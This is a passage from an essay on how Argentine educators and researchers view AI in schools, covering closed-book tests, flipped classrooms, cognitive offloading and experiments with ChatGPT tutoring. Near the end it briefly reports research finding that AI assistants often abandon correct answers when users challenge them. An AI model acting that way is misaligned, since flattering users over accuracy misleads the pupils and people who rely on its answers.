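But knowledge is not enough. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar websites. Despite their training with documents, the historians often trusted a polished site, while the fact-checkers quickly left it to see what others said about the organisation behind it. Bilinkis, who sits on the board of a fact-checking organisation, has good reason to want schools to teach such habits. They could do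 so and still expect pupils to know who Rosas was.

His remarks don't rule this out. He mocks pupils who can recite every river in Europe, but he doesn't say they should know nothing about rivers. And when he calls copying from Google worse than memorising, he concedes that remembering at least involves some mental work.

### Practice with immediate correction

Florencia Salvarezza, a linguist who directs an institute of neuroscience and education in Buenos Aires, makes a different case in the same book. When she asks teachers who play a sport or an instrument how they improve, they say they practise. She thinks children learn to read and calculate the same way, provided that someone corrects their mistakes immediately. A child who goes home and practises that two and two make five reinforces the mistake, and unlearning it is harder than learning the right answer would have been.

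She explains this through the neural networks the child builds, but the advice does not depend on the neuroscience. In experiments, immediate correction does not always work better than correction a day later, but there is much less dispute that learners need to find out about their mistakes.

Her priority is the first years of school. In Finland, she says, first-graders work only with numbers up to ten but learn all the operations with them. She also recalls a young man who came to her because he could not cope with his studies and suspected he had dyslexia. He did not, but he had finished secondary school reading at a fifth-grade level without anyone noticing.

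This is a serious difficulty for open-book exams, because that young man could have taken every source on Caseros into the room and still been unable to compare them. Daniel Susskind, an Oxford specialist in technology and work, takes a similar view of basic skills but is keener on AI. Marin (2026), in *La advertencia de un experto de Oxford*, reports that Susskind wants schools to teach pupils to use AI while strengthening reading, mathematics and critical thinking from the earliest years.

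Salvarezza also sees testing as a way to find out what to teach next, not as a punishment. She compares a school that does not measure what its pupils know to a doctor who diagnoses patients without taking their blood pressure. For this purpose, the teacher needs to see what a child can do without help from Google, a parent or a chatbot. This seems the best reason to keep some closed-book tests, and they need not count towards a final mark.

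Bilinkis and Salvarezza spoke in separate episodes and did not respond to each other. Much of the difference between their views comes from the pupils they have in mind, since he describes a student who researches and writes and she describes a child still learning to read. A school could follow her advice in first grade and much of his by age sixteen, if it made sure in between that pupils could read a difficult text.

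### Turning the lesson around

Bilinkis's main proposal for teaching is the flipped classroom, in which students watch the explanation at home and use class time for exercises, questions and debate. He points out that students usually discover what they have not understood while doing homework, when the teacher is not there. They spend much of the school day in silence, facing forward, which he considers a waste of their time together. He also said that remote lessons had helped some shy students take part, though others felt less comfortable on camera.

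His host was sympathetic, since Misiones had chosen the flipped model for its own teaching platform four years earlier. Salvarezza thought flipped teaching was fine as one part of schooling, but said that in her own university classes, a debate with all the students on Zoom was close to impossible. Her rule was that homework should only practise what the class had already covered, which conflicts with sending the explanation home. But she also demanded immediate correction, which fits the other half of the model, because pupils do the exercises in class, where a teacher can catch their mistakes.

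Research on flipped classrooms is moderately encouraging. Van Alten and colleagues (2019) combined 114 studies in *Effects of Flipping the Classroom on Learning Outcomes and Satisfaction* and found an average gain of 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile. Results were better when teachers added quizzes, as expected from retrieval practice, and when schools did not cut class time. The class-time result counts against Bilinkis's suggestion, near the end of the interview, that children perhaps did not need to spend so many hours at school.

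A randomised trial at the American military academy West Point had less favourable results. Setren and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Flipped Classroom Instruction*, found a short-term gain in mathematics, none in economics and no lasting average effect. Students who were already stronger benefited most, which widened the gap between them and the rest. If that happened among cadets who live on a campus, the gap could easily widen more among children who share a phone or have nowhere quiet to watch a lesson.

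The flipped classroom, part of Bilinkis's 2020 programme, has gained an advantage he could not have had in mind, now that chatbots can write the essays pupils are set to do at home. When pupils write in class, the teacher sees them do it. Bilinkis also suggested using class time for oral presentations and debates, which are hard to delegate to a machine.

He wanted to go further and build a national library of recorded lessons. A teacher in the north-east, he says, doesn't need to record a class on the animals of the north-west when someone who lives there can explain them ten times better, and the video will still be good next year. Today, the quality of the explanation a pupil gets depends on which teacher they happen to have. With the library, teachers would become curators, choosing the best explanation for their class and the curriculum. Argentina already had a public educational portal,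 Educ.ar, and a public educational television channel, so the main new idea was matching the best teacher to every topic.

The plan would save teachers some recording and preparation time, which they might use for part of the extra marking. But it risks turning "curator" into a lesser job. Explaining a subject is one of the ways a teacher finds out what a class has misunderstood, and Salvarezza speaks of noticing the child in the third row who is completely lost. That child can't interrupt a video, so the teacher has to find the confusion afterwards.

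Bilinkis wanted this material to work on phones because most pupils had one, while designers had been making lessons for computers and tablets. His plans for lessons suit phones better than his plans for exams do, since a phone is good enough for watching a short video but poor for comparing three sources and writing two pages about them. In the same interview he advises people to turn off all phone notifications. A school that followed both pieces of advice would let pupils download the lesson and watch it offline.

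## Students using ChatGPT and learning to think critically

The nearest thing to advice from Bilinkis on how much work a pupil at home should hand over to ChatGPT is in *Artificial*, his 2023 book with Mariano Sigman. On his own, he has warned that people lose skills when they delegate and has urged them to learn to use AI. He is not known to have said whether schools should ban or allow ChatGPT.

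*Inteligencia artificial… ¿en la escuela primaria?* (Diez and Sanín Giao, 2024), written for primary school teachers in the city of Buenos Aires, summarises the book's pages on learning. It gets some technical details wrong, giving an early ChatGPT model 1.75 million parameters when its forerunner GPT-3 had 175 billion. But it gives page numbers for what it takes from the book, and its summary is consistent with what Bilinkis has said elsewhere.

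### The advice in *Artificial*

Sigman and Bilinkis call the arrival of conversational AI an "educational earthquake". They fear that schools will stop teaching the value of effort and concentration. People have already lost some skills by relying on convenient tools. Keyboards, for example, have largely replaced handwriting. Schools therefore have to decide which skills they must preserve. Sigman and Bilinkis name four that students should not leave entirely to machines: concentrating, reading well, using language well, and reasoning logically and mathematically.

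The list names the abilities at risk but doesn't settle particular cases. Nearly every school task uses at least one of the four, so much depends on the word "entirely". A pupil hands over a little of her use of language when ChatGPT corrects the spelling in her essay, but almost all of it when ChatGPT writes the essay. The handwriting example also shows how hard it is to know in advance which skills pupils can do without. Longcamp and colleagues (2005) taught letters to children aged three to five, and the older children recognised the letters better after writing them by hand than after typing them.

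Sigman and Bilinkis use the term "cognitive sedentarism" for a lack of mental exercise. They argue that a student has to concentrate on a difficult problem and make a deliberate effort for some time in order to learn. They want students to practise motivating themselves to do this, even on problems with no practical use.

The comparison with exercise works well for particular skills, since a child who never writes an argument will probably write one badly. It is weaker for thinking in general. *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Simons et al., 2016) found that people get better at the tasks they practise, but found little evidence that this improves their everyday thinking. So hard puzzles would not make up for essays a chatbot wrote. They might still teach a child to persist, which is closer to what Sigman and Bilinkis have in mind.

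They also say that students learn effectively only when they are motivated, and that they must believe deeply in the value of what they are taught. "Only" is too strong, because children learn many things that don't interest them. But motivation matters more when a chatbot is at hand, because a pupil who sees no point in an essay has little reason to write it herself.

The book suggests four uses for ChatGPT in class, so it evidently does not advocate a complete ban. Students can talk to simulated historical figures, approach a topic through something they already know or like, practise asking questions, and test themselves. Diez and Sanín Giao describe seventh-graders who used ChatGPT to imagine what people around General San Martín, a leader of Argentine independence, thought of him, and then animated portraits of those people.

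Such conversations are probably fun, but a chatbot playing Urquiza would explain confidently why he broke with Rosas, even though historians disagree about the reasons. Pupils would learn more if they then compared its answers with real letters. Self-testing is better supported by research on memory, though the chatbot has to correct pupils' answers accurately.

### What each tool leaves the student to do

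Delegating to a machine is one kind of cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define as using physical action to make a task less mentally demanding. Writing a shopping list is another. Everyone does this, usually for good reasons, but in school it becomes a problem when the student offloads the part she was supposed to learn.

Suppose a shop raises the price of a 10,000-peso shirt by 20% and later cuts it by 20%. The shirt ends up at 9,600 pesos, because the shop takes the second 20% off 12,000, but many pupils expect the price to return to 10,000.

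| Tool | What it does | What the pupil still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Multiplies the numbers | Decide what to multiply, and notice an implausible result |
| Search engine | Finds pages about successive percentages | Choose a page, understand it and apply it to the shirt |
| Chatbot | Solves the problem and explains it | Paste in the question; anything more is up to her |

How much work a pupil offloads to a chatbot also depends on what she asks for, since she can ask for just a hint. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the links, so a pupil who thinks she is searching may get much the same thing as she would from a chatbot.

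People who defend chatbots often point out that schools survived the calculator. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. This suggests that children should learn a skill before they delegate it. The findings are fairly reassuring about calculators, but they may not apply to chatbots, because the pupils in those studies still had to decide what to calculate.

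Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, compared the search engine and the chatbot more directly by having 54 adults write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% in each of the other groups. In recordings of brain activity, the ChatGPT group also showed the weakest connections between brain regions.

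*La trampa de la inteligencia artificial generativa en las aulas* (Muro, 2026) reports a stronger warning from experts that relying on automatic answers prevents the brain from building complex networks and lowers academic performance. The essay experiment does not support a claim that strong. People will naturally show less brain activity while software writes for them, which is weak evidence of lasting changes, especially in children.

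### The case for guided use

Together, the warnings and classroom uses in *Artificial* suggest that students should use ChatGPT under a teacher's guidance. Fundar (2024), an Argentine think tank, argues for this more explicitly, proposing interactive activities with ChatGPT that supplement the existing curriculum and develop critical thinking. It warns that doing this badly could weaken teaching.

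The argument starts from the fact that students already use these tools. *Inteligencia Artificial en la Educación* (Salazar-Gómez, Sarma and colleagues, 2026), a report for the organisation Argentinos por la Educación, cites the 2025 Kids Online Argentina survey. Of the 9- to 17-year-olds surveyed, 76% knew of generative AI and 58% had used it (74% of those aged 15 to 17). Of the users, 66% had used it for schoolwork, or about 38% of everyone surveyed. Use is probably higher by now. But the schoolwork figures include anyone who had done this even once, and they do not distinguish pupils who asked for an explanation from those who copied an answer.

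Bilinkis himself then argues that students will need AI as adults, and Hadad reports that Bilinkis was still stressing the need to learn to use it in November 2026. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that a twelve-year-old needs lessons in writing prompts. Chatbots are easy to use, and the lessons may be out of date before she starts work. She will probably still need enough knowledge to tell whether an answer is any good.

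A chatbot can do a student's work for her, or it can explain, ask questions and correct her mistakes. Left alone, many students will have it do the work because that is quicker, but a teacher can steer them towards the other uses. If this guidance makes little difference to what students learn, the case for bringing chatbots into class is much weaker.

### What experiments have found

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised it, and then everyone took an exam without notes or help.

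The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and common student mistakes.

| Group | Practice score, compared with textbooks only | Exam score, compared with textbooks only |
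|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Students with GPT Base often just asked for the answer. They did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam than the others. Salazar-Gómez and colleagues call this risk an illusion of learning, in which students mistake familiarity for understanding. They also compare constant help from AI to a crutch that lets a student walk but keeps her from learning to run.

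These results support Bilinkis's worry about delegation better than anything he cites himself. They also suggest that motivation isn't enough, since a student who wants to learn may not notice that she isn't learning. They are less encouraging about guided use, because GPT Tutor's careful design prevented the harm but did not produce better exam results than a textbook, and it required extra work from teachers.

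Students took the exam right after practicing, so the experiment didn't measure what they remembered a week later. GPT-4 got only about half of these problems right. A current model would solve nearly all of them, which would raise the practice scores but also make copying more tempting.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a better result. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied an after-school programme in which secondary students worked on their English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. After six weeks, the students' English scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the added hours and the teachers.

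Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which (about 3%) could test whether AI caused changes in learning. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. How students use a chatbot therefore seems to matter, but it is too early to promise parents that guided use will improve their children's results.

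### Dependence, inequality and bans

Saavedra, of the World Bank, told Himitian that there is a great risk of students becoming dependent on AI. Dependence here means more than frequent use, since an adult who uses a calculator every day may still be able to manage without one. The Turkish students with GPT Base, however, did worse once they had to work alone.

*Creo que es un idiota rico* (Parera, 2026) reports that Wayne Holmes, who studies AI and education at University College London, shares Saavedra's concern about inequality and warned that AI in classrooms could deepen the educational gap. In a harsh reply to the head of the chip maker Nvidia, Holmes also rejected the idea that AI makes studying mathematics unnecessary. Sigman and Bilinkis similarly count mathematical reasoning among the abilities to keep.

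Susskind, the Oxford specialist, fears a different gap and told Marin that students who are not taught with AI will fall behind. All three may be right about different students. A student who reads and calculates well can spot a poor answer and ask for a better explanation, while a weaker one may copy it. But a chatbot also costs far less than the private tutors some families pay for, so students from poor families have more to gain if it teaches well. The disagreement is largely about whether AI can teach weak students without doing their work for them, and the experiments so far haven't shown whether it can.

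Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. El Salvador's government, by contrast, has agreed with an AI company to bring AI tutoring to public schools nationwide, according to Salazar-Gómez and colleagues.

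In Argentina too, a group of experts declared in September 2026 that it was time to remove ChatGPT from the classroom, according to El Destape's *Fuerte pronunciamiento de expertos argentinos sobre el uso de IA* (2026). Petrella (2026), in *¿Educar en contra de la inteligencia artificial?*, explains the reasoning behind such views, which is that AI produces the result the teacher asked for but removes the process by which the student would have learned to produce it and to think.

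That is a good reason to keep AI away from many tasks, but a ban at school does not stop pupils using it at home. It may leave them with only unguided use, which did the damage in Turkey. But a school that bans chatbots may not lose much, because the benefits of guidance have been uneven. New York's age limit seems easier to defend than a moratorium for everyone, because it gives younger children time to learn to read, write and calculate before they can delegate these tasks. The limit would still rule out projects like the one on San Martín.

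The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs school programmes in many countries, lets students learn with help from AI, as they can with help from a teacher, but requires assessed work to be their own. This resembles Bilinkis's 2020 rule about asking a friend, and it is just as hard to enforce.

### How to question an answer

Critical thinking means judging whether a claim is well supported, partly by checking its source and reasoning. Sigman and Bilinkis hope writing prompts will revive the Socratic value of questions and conversation. But Socrates questioned people who thought they knew something until they found they could not defend it, whereas a pupil who types a prompt is only asking for an answer. The exercise becomes more Socratic if the chatbot questions her or if she challenges its answers.

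Diez and Sanín Giao add that a clear and precise answer depends on a clear and precise prompt. A good prompt makes a relevant answer more likely, but a chatbot can still answer a clear question with a precise date that is wrong.

If a pupil reads in a ChatGPT answer that Urquiza turned against Rosas because his province wanted to trade abroad, she can ask for the evidence, open the documents cited, and check that they exist and support the claim. Then she can look for a historian who gives a different reason and decide which account is more convincing. The IB does not accept AI as a documentary source, so its students have to look beyond ChatGPT's answer anyway.

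Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor way to check its answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which can make checking feel pointless. A pupil who has found twenty correct answers in a row will probably not check the next one. A teacher could get round this by giving the class an answer with a planted error and telling them to find it.

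Petrella (2026), in *¿Qué es el ChatGPT?*, suggests that students can ask different questions about AI in each school subject to form their own judgement. In history, for instance, they might check the sources, and in mathematics they might look for the faulty step in a solution.

Young children can start with something simpler. Diez and Sanín Giao describe a first-grade project in which pupils worked with a program that sorts healthy food from junk food after people give it labelled examples. A six-year-old can understand why the program may well put a green apple with the junk food if all the apples in the examples are red.
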